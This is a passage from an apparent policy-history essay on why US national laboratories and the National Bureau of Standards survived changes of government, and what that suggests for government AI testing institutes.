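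The National Nuclear Security Administration, which supervises the three weapons laboratories, reversed its dismissals much faster. It sent notices to 325 of its roughly 2,000 federal employees but dismissed fewer than 50, according to Wehner (2025), in *Trump administration fires nearly 50 nuclear security office employees*. Its acting director, Teresa Robbins, withdrew many of the notices on Friday night, a day after they went out. Officials then had trouble reaching the employees because the agency had cut off their work email and did not have their personal contact details, as the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear agency struggles to contact fired employees* (2025) reported.

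The department told E&E News that the dismissed employees had "primarily administrative and clerical roles" (*DOE fires and then rehires nuclear staff*). Democrats and some current and former employees disputed its count. On either account, the notices went to the federal officials who supervise the weapons laboratories. The scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia worked for the contractors that run the laboratories, and the dismissals did not cover them.

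The Washington Examiner's *Sweeping layoffs hit federal energy and environment employees across agencies* seems to contradict this pattern. It reports that Senator Patty Murray of Washington said the people dismissed included employees at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which Battelle runs. She may have meant the department's own employees there, since every contractor-run laboratory has a federal office on site to supervise it. Her figure of "hundreds" also covered the Hanford nuclear site and a federal hydroelectric agency.

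### Layoffs at a contractor-run laboratory

Working for a contractor did not protect people from layoffs when money ran short. The National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado lost about 7 per cent of its staff in two rounds of layoffs. The dismissals at the National Energy Technology Laboratory covered about 4 per cent of its staff, and the department reversed them within a month. These figures are enough to reject the idea that contractor staff were simply safer, but they can't show which laboratory lost more people overall, because they leave out people who took deferred resignation and anything that happened at the energy technology laboratory after March 2025.

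The Colorado staff had no lawsuit like the one that got the federal employees their jobs back. The unions had argued that the government broke the rules for dismissing civil servants, and those rules do not cover a contractor's employees. An operator that receives less money can usually just reduce its staff.

In fiscal year 2025, research spending rose at 27 FFRDCs and fell at 14, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. The National Center's *Total and federally financed R&D expenditures* shows that spending rose by 13 per cent at Argonne and fell by 8 per cent at Fermilab, from $425 million to $392 million. All of these centres had operating contracts, so the contracts can't explain why their spending moved in different directions.

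The events of 2025 and 2026 suggest that contracts protect laboratory staff from orders about federal employees but not from budget cuts. One such order hit a fossil fuel laboratory that the administration had reasons to like, because its staff were federal employees. Budget cuts can target particular research, and one hit a contractor-run laboratory known for renewable energy. A new president's attempt to shrink the civil service may therefore miss the contractor-run laboratories, but a president who dislikes a laboratory's research can still cut its budget.

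### Orders and incentives

The department can also give a contractor orders. The contracts list the department directives that the contractor must follow, and the department's contracting officer can add to the list. A secretary who wants a laboratory to change its security rules or its travel policy doesn't have to wait for the contract to expire.

Some critics think this supervision has removed much of the independence the contracts once gave the laboratories. In 2013 three think tanks with quite different politics, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the Center for American Progress and the Heritage Foundation, complained that officials approved in advance and then rechecked decisions that laboratory managers should make. The Congressional Research Service reports that they blamed the hundreds of federal employees in the site offices. They wanted the government to set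 the direction, provide the money and let the laboratories decide how to do the work.

Congress has often wanted closer supervision of the laboratories. GAO has listed the Department of Energy's contract management as a high-risk area for fraud and waste since the early 1990s, though it later narrowed the warning to nuclear security and clean-up work. Scandals such as the disappearance of classified hard drives make it harder to run the laboratories at arm's length, because senators who read about them will probably ask for more supervision.

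An operator may also do what it thinks the department wants without being ordered to, because the department decides its fee and whether to extend its contract. On December 1, 2025, the day the Colorado laboratory was renamed, its operator changed its own name from the Alliance for Sustainable Energy to the Alliance for Energy Innovation, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026). The list does not record whose idea this was, but a private organisation would have had little reason to drop "Sustainable" from its name that day unless it wanted to please the government.

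The same incentives affect the choice of director. An energy secretary does not employ a laboratory's director, so can't dismiss one as directly as the Commerce Department removed Collin Burns from the US AI institute. The secretary has to go through the operator, which takes longer and may attract attention. But an operator that hopes to keep its contract for another five years is unlikely to fight hard for a director the secretary distrusts. The contract probably protects directors best when a secretary's objection is mild or hard to defend in public.

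### Replacing the operator of Los Alamos

The University of California ran Los Alamos from the Second World War until 2006. It lost sole control after a series of failures. In 2000 two computer hard drives went missing. In 2003 the energy secretary announced he would open the contract to bids. The next year, staff mishandled classified data and a laser accident partly blinded a student. The laboratory shut down for seven months, at a cost of $370 million. A new company, Los Alamos National Security, took over in June 2006, with the university as one of its partners.

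The new operator had problems too. An investigation in 2016 found that the laboratory had mishandled hazardous waste, and nine workers were injured during maintenance of an electrical substation. The Obama administration had already decided not to extend the contract, and in 2018 the Trump administration awarded it to Triad National Security, a partnership of Battelle, Texas A&M and, once again, the University of California. Journalists asked how much would improve with one of the previous managers still there.

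In both cases the government had complaints about management, replaced the operator and kept the laboratory. Most of the scientists kept doing the same work for a new employer. Neither change looks like a new president's attack on the laboratory, because the first took effect in George W. Bush's sixth year in office, and the second began under one president and finished under another from the opposing party.

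The contracts may also protect the laboratories in a way their supporters mention less often, because an angry Congress or energy secretary can punish the operator without closing the laboratory. Officials unhappy with an office of civil servants can replace its head, but then have few options short of reorganising it. The idea is hard to test, because nobody knows what Congress would have done about Los Alamos without an operator to blame.

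Replacing an operator is fairly common. Ten of the 16 contractor-run laboratories have had at least one new operator since 1998, according to the government's list, though some changes were mainly legal, as when the University of Chicago handed Argonne to a company called UChicago Argonne. From fiscal year 1998 to 2009, Congress's appropriations acts required competition for the laboratory contracts unless the energy secretary granted a waiver and explained it in detail. The Energy Department concluded that the new contractors had mostly not performed better than the old ones.

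### The centres that lost their status

Contractor management is not enough to protect a research body. Contractors manage all FFRDCs, yet the number of FFRDCs fell from 74 in fiscal year 1969 to 34 in 1982. It recovered slightly, to 39 in 1996 and 42 in 2021, and stood at 41 in February 2026.

Education research suffered most. The National Science Foundation's *Annotated List of 36 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)* includes 32 education centres, run by universities and regional non-profits. Five lost their status at the end of fiscal year 1969, a few months after Richard Nixon became president, and the other 27 at the end of fiscal year 1972, more than three years into his presidency. The centres had the same status as Los Alamos and were spread over much of the country, but the government no longer wanted the arrangement.

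A centre can lose the status and stay open. The military created more than 70 such centres between the start of the Second World War and 1991, and only ten still had the status in 1995. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the Defense Department had discontinued some because it no longer needed them, but had far more often removed the status and let them carry on. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, for instance, lost the status in fiscal year 1978 and continued to work for the government. Unlike a government office, a private research organisation can look for other contracts when its sponsor loses interest, so its staff may stay on after a decision that would have ended a federal laboratory.

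The energy agencies' record is especially useful because these centres shared an owner with today's laboratories. Ten of them left the list between 1968 and 2001. Most were simply removed from it, including the Bettis and Knolls laboratories, which design reactors for the Navy and are still open. But the Cambridge Electron Accelerator, run by Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, closed in 1974, and the Energy Technology Engineering Center, run by the company Rockwell, closed in 1995. Anyone who looks only at the 16 contractor-run laboratories that remain will miss these closures and overestimate how well the contracts protect laboratories.

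The contracts are not necessary for survival either. The National Energy Technology Laboratory, whose origins go back to the Bureau of Mines' work on explosives in 1910, has never had a management contract for the whole laboratory. It has outlasted the bureau and been through more changes of president than any contractor-run laboratory, although it became an official national laboratory only about 25 years ago.

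### Two British laboratories

Britain has tried both contractor and public management at the National Physical Laboratory, its measurement institute and a rough counterpart of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 1995 a Conservative government handed the laboratory's management to a subsidiary of Serco, an outsourcing company. At the start of 2015 a Conservative-led coalition took it back through a government-owned company. The laboratory stayed open under the contractor when the governing party changed in 1997 and 2010, and under public management when Labour won in 2024.

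Contractors also ran the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, from 1993 until July 2021, when the Ministry of Defence took it back. Conservative ministers made both decisions, so neither was an attempt by a new governing party to undo its predecessor's work.

Both laboratories have survived changes of governing party under contractors and, so far, under public management. This is limited evidence, because there are only two cases and the governing party has changed only once under public management. A simpler explanation for the Atomic Weapons Establishment's survival is that every British government since the 1950s has kept nuclear weapons and needed people to make and maintain the warheads, whoever employed them.

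## The view that nuclear weapons work protects the laboratories

Every American president since Truman has kept nuclear weapons, and few people know how to design or maintain them. On this view, the laboratories have lasted because no government can do without that knowledge, and the other explanations are secondary. Congress assigned weapons work by statute because it wanted the weapons. Members of Congress from New Mexico defend jobs that any government would have paid for. The Department of Energy could replace the operator of Los Alamos because nobody seriously considered closing the laboratory.

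If this view is right, the weapons laboratories should have been in danger when the country needed fewer weapons, and laboratories that do no weapons work should be in danger most of the time.

### The end of nuclear testing

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*. The tests showed whether a warhead worked and whether its designers understood it, and *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) calls them "final exams" for both.

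In 1992, after the Cold War ended, President George H. W. Bush halted the production of nuclear weapons and Congress suspended testing for nine months. Members of both parties backed the suspension and attached it to an energy spending bill, which Bush signed "very reluctantly", according to von Hippel's *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019). Bill Clinton extended the suspension in July 1993. The Nevada site where most of the tests took place no longer conducts full-scale ones, according to NNSS's *Stockpile Stewardship*.

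The three weapons laboratories now looked more vulnerable than the others. The American Prospect (1992) said the government might gradually defund them as "relics". *The national labs and their future* argued that their missions "must change", but that Oak Ridge, Argonne and Brookhaven had a continuing role in science.

### A new task and a new budget

Someone still had to judge whether thousands of ageing warheads would work. Reis chaired a small team from the three laboratories and the department's weapons office, which proposed a way to judge this without nuclear explosions. The approach, called stockpile stewardship, breaks the explosion into parts that scientists can study separately. At Los Alamos, an X-ray machine photographs imploding mock warhead cores made from a substitute for plutonium. In Nevada, scientists do similar experiments with real plutonium, but too little to start a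 nuclear explosion. At Livermore, lasers compress capsules of fusion fuel to reproduce some of the conditions inside a warhead. Supercomputers combine the results into simulations of the whole weapon. Each year, the secretaries of defense and energy certify the stockpile's safety and performance.

The team put the cost at $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about as much as the testing programme had cost, and recommended a major new facility at each of the three laboratories. Laboratory staff helped write the plan, and unsurprisingly no laboratory lost by it. But Congress and outside technical advisers also endorsed it. The defense authorization act for 1994, which the Department of Energy (2015) credits with establishing the programme, directed the government to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons.

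Stewardship gave politicians who disagreed about nuclear weapons the same reason to fund the laboratories. Clinton wanted a treaty banning all tests, and he relied on the laboratory directors' assurance that the arsenal could be maintained without testing. When he announced his decision in August 1995, he listed the maintenance of the laboratories among the treaty's safeguards, according to the United Nations' *Statement on a comprehensive test-ban treaty* (1995). The next month, in *Statement on the Future of Federal Laboratories* (1995), he called the "continued vitality of all three" weapons laboratories essential. Henry Kissinger and two other former officials argued against the treaty in 1999, saying that stewardship was not yet mature enough to replace testing. But anyone who wanted to resume testing would also need the laboratories. The Senate never approved the treaty, and the stewardship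 programme continued.

The laboratories no longer depended on designing new weapons. Los Alamos and Livermore produced competing concepts for a replacement warhead after 2005. Congress declined to develop either one, and both laboratories stayed open.

The need for weapons doesn't fully explain why there are three laboratories. Los Alamos and Livermore both design warheads, and a country that needs one design laboratory may not need two. Supporters can reply that each checks the other's work, which matters more when nobody can settle a dispute with a nuclear test. A plan that gives each laboratory one big facility also looks like something their congressional delegations would have wanted.

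### Weapons and science budgets

The weapons laboratories are funded differently from the rest. Weapons make up 86 per cent of Los Alamos's 2027 budget request and science less than 1 per cent, according to *Los Alamos National Laboratory FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request*, by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico. The group's *Sandia National Laboratories FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request* (2026) puts the weapons share at 63 per cent at Sandia, which also works for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Weapons programmes supplied about four-fifths of Livermore's Department of Energy funding in 2025, according to the department's *FY26 LLNL Laboratory Table* (2025). At Argonne they supplied about 1 per cent in 2026.

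The table below compares the three weapons laboratories with five that the Office of Science oversees. The 1998 figures come from Issues in Science and Technology's *Fixing the National Laboratory System* and the later ones from the Department of Energy.

| Laboratory | 1998 ($ million) | 2026 ($ million) | 2027 request ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos (weapons) | 1,146 | 5,125 | 6,754 |
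| Sandia (weapons) | 1,307 | 3,205 | 3,976 |
| Lawrence Livermore (weapons) | 1,080 | 2,646 | 3,204 |
| Oak Ridge | 605 | 2,215 | 1,860 |
| Lawrence Berkeley | 268 | 1,034 | 831 |
| Argonne | 579 | 910 | 754 |
| Pacific Northwest | 494 | 776 | 619 |
| Brookhaven | 480 | 741 | 644 |

Weapons work helped, but a laboratory could do well without much of it. From 1998 to 2026 the weapons laboratories' combined budget tripled, while that of the five science laboratories grew to about 2.3 times its earlier size. Prices roughly doubled over the same period. The comparison is rough because the 1998 figures include money from outside the department and the later ones don't. Los Alamos accounts for more than half of the weapons laboratories' increase. Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley both grew faster than Livermore, though Livermore's outside work might explain some of that gap.

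President Trump's 2027 budget request fits the weapons view better. It would give the three weapons laboratories 27 per cent more than in 2026, and the ten Office of Science laboratories 14 per cent less. Of those ten, only Fermilab would gain. The president requested $27.4 billion for all weapons activities, including the factories, compared with the $20.4 billion Congress provided in the regular 2026 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

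House appropriators were more even-handed, proposing a bill that would raise nuclear security funding by $1.7 billion and science funding by $125 million above 2026 levels, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. This president would let most of the science laboratories shrink, so they depend more on Congress than the weapons laboratories do.

### Why the science laboratories lasted

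One reason is that many outsiders need the science laboratories' machines. By 1971 university physicists usually ran their experiments at the Atomic Energy Commission's accelerator laboratories but planned them and analysed the results at their universities, according to GAO's *Use And Operating Costs Of The Atomic Energy Commission's High Energy Accelerators* (1971). A university in a state without a laboratory could therefore have reason to object if one closed. Some later machines served other fields. In the early 1980s Lawrence Berkeley's director tried to launch a new light source for materials scientists (Westfall, *Retooling for the Future*, 2008). Even the 2027 budget, which would cut Argonne and Oak Ridge, includes $1.2 billion to support seven AI supercomputers at the two laboratories, according to the White House.

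Another possible reason is that closing a nuclear site doesn't end the government's spending on it. In 2026, Rocky Flats, a closed weapons plant in Colorado, received $25 million, and the Energy Technology Engineering Center, also closed, received $10 million. These costs reduce the savings from closing a site, but they are small compared with the budget of most working laboratories. They also don't protect the scientists, because the government can pay for clean-up without paying for research.

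The science laboratories may also get some protection from belonging to the same system as the weapons laboratories. In his 1995 statement, Clinton defended the laboratories of three agencies together and rejected "senseless closures" in general, but the example he discussed at most length was nuclear weapons. A science laboratory could benefit from that argument without maintaining any warheads. The protection is probably weak, however, since the 2027 request treated the two groups differently. Belonging to the system also didn't save several accelerator centres.

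### The accelerators that closed

Fourteen universities formed the Midwestern Universities Research Association in 1954 to design large accelerators, according to the University of Wisconsin's Physical Sciences Laboratory, which traces its origins to the association. Riordan writes that the project was a reaction to the Atomic Energy Commission's lavish spending on East and West Coast accelerators. *MURA and the AEC* (Physics Today, 1964) reports that the commission declined that year to build the association's proposed machine and redirected its scientists to designing a much larger one, a project that would move to Argonne. The University of Wisconsin took over the association's assets in 1967.

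The Princeton-Pennsylvania Accelerator did get built, and it cost about $5 million a year to run. When budgets tightened in the late 1960s, the commission at first spread the cuts across all its accelerators. In October 1969 its panel of physicists warned that this was damaging every centre. They recommended cutting funding for the Princeton machine, which had the lowest energy, but keeping it open. After another budget cut, the commission decided to close it by the end of fiscal year 1971, and the panel agreed. GAO reports that one laboratory, evidently Princeton's, had proposed a major shift into another field of research. The commission rejected the proposal after considering its scientific merits and the tight budget.

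Richard Nixon's 1970 budget cut the Cambridge Electron Accelerator's federal funding by 30 per cent, and the laboratory had to lay off 68 people, Magalif reported in *Electron Accelerator Must Cut Out 68 Jobs*. According to Physics Today, the commission ranked its six accelerators two years later in case it had to make more cuts, and put Cambridge last. The Cambridge accelerator closed in 1974.

Princeton and Cambridge had the two least powerful machines and did only high-energy physics. Berkeley's accelerator was barely more powerful than Cambridge's and also lost funding, but the laboratory around it worked in several fields, so it didn't depend on one machine. Stanford's accelerator laboratory did only high-energy physics too, but its machine was among the most powerful in the country and its budget rose. The commission also had to find money for the future Fermilab, which it expected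 to need more than $40 million a year by 1975. A science laboratory was safer if it had a leading machine or several kinds of work, and none of this had much to do with weapons.

### The weapons plants that closed

Weapons work did not protect every factory either. Rocky Flats, which made the plutonium cores of warheads, closed, as did plants at Pinellas in Florida and Mound in Ohio, though all three worked more directly on the weapons than the laboratories did. The weapons complex also employed more than 100,000 skilled workers in nine states during the Cold War, and having many jobs in many states was the pattern that seemed safest in the comparison of the Superconducting Super Collider with the Bureau of Mines.

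The need for nuclear weapons protected the laboratories but not Rocky Flats. The government could stop making warheads for a while, but it still had to check the ones it had, which numbered about 11,000 when Bush left office. The laboratories' research even made it easier to manage without Rocky Flats. In 2006 Los Alamos and Livermore estimated that most plutonium cores in most types of warhead would last at least 85 years, so the government didn't need to replace them soon. Other plants, such as Pantex in Texas and Y-12 in Tennessee, stayed open because the remaining warheads still needed maintenance.

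The government has since changed its policy on production. Congress now requires the government to build the capacity to make 80 plutonium cores a year, and the 2027 budget request would raise spending on modernising production by 65 per cent, to $8.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Whether security would protect the AI institutes

Both AI institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025 and put more emphasis on security, and there is a good case that this helps them. Politicians who disagree about regulating AI companies can still agree that somebody should find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons. The British institute has received more money since its name changed, and the Trump administration asked Congress for a much larger budget for the American one. Some of this support would probably have come anyway, because AI became much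 more capable in the same period.

But stewardship protected the weapons laboratories partly because nobody else could do the work. Los Alamos National Laboratory writes that policymakers would trust the laboratories if they said the country had to resume nuclear testing. The US AI safety institute has no comparable position. Once its subject became a security matter, the president gave the lead on cyber testing to other agencies, so the institute can lose work even if the government values AI testing highly.

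Security work also tends to become secret. The 2026 order classified the cyber testing process, and the institute largely stopped publishing its results on particular models. Supporters of the security role can point out that the weapons laboratories do secret work and still publish. Reis and colleagues explain that scientists can publish much of the laser fusion research, which lets weapons scientists work with academics and helps maintain public confidence in them. The US institute does something similar when it publishes guidance on testing methods. But the government is the only customer for a nuclear warhead, while millions of people and companies use AI models. A hospital choosing a model needs to know how that model performed, which guidance on testing methods doesn't show.

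## The view that institutions survive by adapting to each government

The weapons laboratories kept their budgets after the Cold War because they could offer a new task, which their own staff helped design. Some people think laboratories in general survive this way. Each government arrives with its own priorities, and a laboratory that adopts them can keep its scientists and machines. The new president gets results sooner than he would by building a new laboratory, so he has little reason to close the old one.

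A statute or a powerful senator helps a laboratory resist a president, but a laboratory that adapts may not need to resist. If this view is right, we would expect laboratories to change their work often, and the ones that close to be those that couldn't change.

### Oak Ridge from the bomb to supercomputers

The government established Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in 1943, as part of the Manhattan Project, to find a way to produce explosives for the atomic bomb. Its staff did this with the Graphite Reactor, according to the ORNL Review (1992), the laboratory's own magazine. The end of the war would have been a natural time to close the laboratory.

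Instead, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's scientists worked on reactors for peaceful uses. The laboratory counts thirteen reactors in its history. Their radiation gave biologists a subject to study, including the genetic damage it causes. The Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory* lists Alexander Hollaender and William and Liane Russell among the laboratory's outstanding radiation biologists. By 1992 the laboratory also worked on medical diagnosis, energy and the environment. In a history of its first fifty years, a chapter on "Responding to Social Needs" comes just before one on "Energy Technologies", an order that probably reflects the politics of the 1960s and 1970s.

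The laboratory later added national security and high-performance computing to its work. It built Titan, for a time the world's fastest supercomputer, and now stands to get some of the AI supercomputers proposed in the president's 2027 budget request.

Oak Ridge mostly added work and gave up little of what it already did. The Tennessee Encyclopedia also lists three of its neutron physicists, and decades later the laboratory was still running a large neutron source for visiting researchers. This makes adaptation easier than it sounds, because a laboratory with several fields can expand the one that a new government likes and wait for the others to come back into favour.

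This history is limited as evidence because almost any institution would change its work over eighty years, whether or not the changes helped it survive. We learn more from a laboratory that tried to adapt and closed anyway. The Princeton-Pennsylvania Accelerator proposed a major shift into another field around 1970, but the Atomic Energy Commission turned the proposal down and closed the laboratory. So a laboratory can adapt only if the agency that would pay for the new work agrees to it.

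### The National Laboratory of the Rockies

On December 1, 2025, the Department of Energy imposed a new name on the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado, making it the National Laboratory of the Rockies, effective immediately. The government had founded the laboratory in response to the 1973 oil crisis. Its stated purpose was to develop renewable energy and energy efficiency and bring them into use, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Strikes ‘Renewable’ From National Renewable Energy Lab* (2025), and its scientists had made advances in solar cells and wind power.

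Audrey Robertson, the assistant secretary responsible for the laboratory, said in a news release from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (2025) that the department was "no longer picking and choosing energy sources". Its highest priority was research that would restore American manufacturing, lower costs and help meet rising demand for energy. The laboratory's director, Jud Virden, welcomed a "broader applied energy mission". The laboratory's remit formally grew to include any source of energy. But the administration was also attacking wind and solar power, so renewable energy could well get a smaller share of the work.

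The laboratory had most of the protections that people credit for helping the others survive. A contractor ran it, and it was one of the largest employers in its county. The department still changed the laboratory's name and remit in a day. Contracts and local jobs may make a laboratory hard to close, but they give it little protection against a change of remit.

Accepting the new remit has not yet brought the laboratory much security either. Its second round of layoffs came two months after the renaming, and the president then asked Congress to cut its funding by about half. A defender of adaptation could argue that the cuts would have been deeper if the laboratory had resisted, which may be true but can't be checked. The administration may also still see it as a renewable energy laboratory despite the new name, in which case the staff would need years of different work to change that view.

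### The Genesis Mission

About a week before the renaming, the same administration gave all 17 laboratories a part in one of its favourite projects, the Genesis Mission, a national effort to use AI in scientific research. In the order that launched it, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), Trump called for work "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project, which he named as a basis for the national laboratories.

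The order tells the energy secretary to build a "closed-loop AI experimentation platform" from the government's supercomputers and scientific data, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI* (2025). In a closed loop, the system uses the result of each experiment to choose the next one. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, leads the department's work, while Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, leads the overall mission, according to the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*.

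The laboratories had bought supercomputers to simulate warheads and do basic science, and had collected data for many other purposes. When a president wanted AI for science, they already had much of what he needed, which is good evidence for the adaptation view. An institution that owned only one specialised machine would have had less to offer.

But the mission has not protected the laboratories' overall budgets. The president's 2027 request would cut funding for most of the science laboratories, despite the new money for AI computing. A laboratory can have a leading part in a president's favourite project and still have to dismiss chemists. Adaptation seems to affect which scientists keep their jobs at least as much as whether the laboratory stays open.

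NIST also joined the mission. In August 2026 it announced that it would carry out two efforts through its centers for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure (NIST (2026)), which are separate from the center that tests frontier models.

### Carpenter's theory of reputation

An agency that survives only by doing what each government wants has no real independence. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter offers a more hopeful account in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter 2020, first published in 2001). He studies federal agencies between 1862 and 1928 and asks why the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture came to shape policy themselves while the Interior Department did not.

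He answers that agencies gain autonomy when their middle-ranking officials earn a reputation for providing a unique service well. They have to earn it among groups that otherwise have little in common. A politician who overrules such an agency has to face all of those groups. An agency with only one kind of supporter is weaker because it is in trouble whenever that group is out of favour.

This resembles the argument about local jobs, except that the supporters value the agency's work rather than the jobs it provides. It also resembles adaptation, because an agency has to do things that people want. It differs from adaptation when an agency reaches a conclusion that the government dislikes. An agency that survives by pleasing the government is likely to give way, but one with Carpenter's kind of reputation should be able to hold out, because its supporters will defend it.

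NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, faced that situation in 1953, soon after a change of president and governing party. The case is a useful test because it falls outside the period Carpenter studied, and because the bureau, like AI testers now, told the public whether companies' products worked as claimed.

### The battery additive

The bureau maintained the country's measurement standards, did research for the military, and tested a few products for other agencies. *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter in NIST's history of itself, puts the bureau's testing for regulators in 1952 at only $25,000, or 0.05 per cent of its spending.

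One of those products was AD-X2, a powder that Jess Ritchie of Oakland, California, sold to car owners and businesses. He claimed that it could revive worn-out lead-acid batteries. The bureau's chemists found that it was mainly a mixture of two common salts, magnesium sulfate and sodium sulfate. The bureau had tested battery additives since 1919 and had never found one that helped. In 1931 it had published a general warning about them without naming brands, and Ritchie wanted it to make an exception for AD-X2.

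The chemists tested AD-X2 by adding it to some cells of a battery and leaving at least one cell untreated. The treated cells performed no better after charging. Ritchie replied that the bureau had used the wrong procedure and pointed to his many satisfied customers. The bureau's director, Allen Astin, answered that a customer who treated all his batteries couldn't know how they would have performed without the powder. Slow, careful charging often revives a battery anyway, and AD-X2 came with good instructions for looking after one.

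The bureau normally avoided naming products in public, but in 1950 it let the National Better Business Bureau, a private group that campaigned against false advertising, name AD-X2 in a bulletin. A government circular on additives followed in January 1951. Ritchie's sales fell from $75,000 in the first quarter of that year to $40,000 in the last. He asked his distributors to write to their senators, and 28 senators wrote to the bureau in six months. The bureau continued testing at the request of the Post Office and the Federal Trade Commission, and got the same result each time. On February 24, 1953, the Post Office began returning Ritchie's mail to its senders, marked "Fraudulent".

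### Astin's dismissal and return

By then Dwight Eisenhower had become president, the first Republican in twenty years. His commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, was a businessman who had promised to improve the climate for business. Weeks helped get the Post Office's order suspended after three days. On March 4 his assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, who had run a pen company, ordered the bureau to stop giving out information on battery additives. A department official told the bureau to burn its copies of the circular, but they settled on locking them away instead. A bureau employee photographed the underlying data so that it would survive.

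On March 24 Sheaffer told Astin that Weeks wanted his resignation. This was legal, since the director served at the president's pleasure, but no administration had asked a director to resign before. A week later Weeks told a Senate committee that the bureau had not been "sufficiently objective" because it ignored "the play of the market place". His better argument was that a bureau that supposedly neither approved nor condemned products could in practice ruin a small company, and that if its scientists made a mistake, the company would have little chance against the federal government.

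The scientists had not made a mistake, and their colleagues reacted angrily. Newspapers and dozens of scientific organisations condemned the dismissal, according to Martin's *Acid Test*. As many as 400 of the bureau's staff threatened to quit. The head of its weapons divisions warned that losing staff would set back the country's guided missile programme. On May 1 Astin spoke to some 500 physicists about the bureau's values, according to APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024).

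By then Weeks had begun to retreat. He wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the bureau's work on AD-X2, but its president, Detlev Bronk, refused to organise the review unless Astin stayed on for the time being. Bronk also sat on the bureau's Visiting Committee, a group of outside scientists that Congress had required by law. On April 17, the day before the resignation would have taken effect, Weeks announced that Astin would remain temporarily. In August, after the Visiting Committee unanimously recommended keeping Astin, Weeks made the appointment permanent. Sheaffer resigned in September. Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) reported that the Academy's reviewers found the bureau's testing "excellent" and AD-X2 "without merit". Astin remained director until 1969, and Weeks became a strong supporter of the bureau.

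Carpenter's theory explains most of this well. The bureau's defenders included academic physicists, newspaper editors, weapons engineers and the president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, and they had different reasons to care. But the bureau's reputation did not prevent the dismissal, perhaps because Weeks was new and did not know how many people valued the bureau. It also did little to help the bureau with the senators who questioned Astin in June. Most of them could not see why experienced businessmen would keep buying a useless powder.

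Besides its reputation, the bureau had the Visiting Committee, which gave the scientists a formal way to put pressure on Weeks, and the missile work, which made a wave of resignations dangerous for the whole government. Without these, a few thousand angry scientists might have had much less effect. The US AI institute lost two heads within months in 2026 and largely stopped publishing results on particular models. It had defenders in both parties but nothing comparable to the bureau's half-century of work with science and industry.

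### What the bureau gave up

Astin kept his job and never changed the finding, but the bureau itself changed. Weeks had appointed a second committee, under Mervin Kelly of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to examine all of the bureau's work. It found that weapons work had crowded out basic science and recommended moving that work to the military. In September 1953 about 2,000 people in four divisions were transferred to the Army and the Navy, although they stayed at the same sites. NIST's history attributes the transfer partly to the battery affair.

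The Kelly committee also wanted the commerce secretary to share responsibility for policy on testing commercial products, so that the bureau could keep to science. The bureau eventually stopped testing such products. As far as the historian could find out, nobody lifted the ban on distributing the circular on battery additives, even after the Academy had confirmed the results.

The Post Office cancelled its fraud order against Ritchie in August 1953, and the Federal Trade Commission dismissed its complaint in 1956, after an examiner had decided that customers' testimony balanced the scientific evidence. In 1953 the bureau's staff had also treated three of the six cells in its own power supply with a battery additive and put all six back into service. The bureau reported that after ten and a half years the treated cells had on average 3.5 per cent of the capacity of the untreated ones.

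In 1988 an act of Congress renamed the bureau the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It had already survived many changes of president and has survived more since. The word "technology" suits an agency that now helps small manufacturers as well as maintaining measurement standards. With the AI Safety Institute in 2023, the agency returned to judging particular companies' products, work that had caused it much trouble seventy years earlier.

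### Changing topics and changing results

The main objection to adaptation is that it can go too far, as when a testing body changes its findings to survive. If the bureau had announced in 1953 that AD-X2 worked after all, it would probably have pleased Weeks and kept its budget. It would also have become useless as a testing body, because nobody could have trusted its next result.

Defenders of adaptation reply that a laboratory can change its topics without changing its results. Voters elect governments partly to decide what public money should pay for, and a scientist who moves from wind turbines to gas turbines hasn't said anything false. Astin seems to have held a similar view. He obeyed the order to stop giving out information and accepted the loss of the weapons work, but he told the Senate that "a specific, reproducible observation is a fact that knows no favorites".

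This reply works well for most of what the national laboratories do. Oak Ridge's biologists did not have to falsify anything when the laboratory bought a supercomputer. The new remit in Colorado would become a problem of honesty only if the department wanted staff to misreport solar power's cost or performance, and nothing in the announcement suggests that.

It works less well for testing bodies, because a government can get much of the benefit of a false result by preventing a true one. Sheaffer stopped the chemists from sending their data to people who asked for it, though he never asked them to alter it. For a car owner deciding whether to buy AD-X2, the effect was much the same as if the chemists had never done the tests. A government can also take a subject away from a testing body before anyone has tested it. The government then has no finding to suppress or director to dismiss, and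 outsiders may not notice what they are missing.

A change of topic is therefore less likely to do harm when others can do the work. If the Colorado laboratory does less research on solar cells, universities and companies can still do some of it, though perhaps more slowly. But few outsiders can examine an unreleased AI model, so when a government tells its testers to drop a subject, the public may learn nothing about it until after the model is on sale.

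## The view that public technical bodies should not be made hard to close

Defenders of adaptation accept that voters may decide what public money pays for. Some critics go further and argue that a government should be able to close a technical body about as easily as an earlier one opened it. They see the laboratories' eighty-year survival as a warning against making an AI institute permanent.

### The case against permanence

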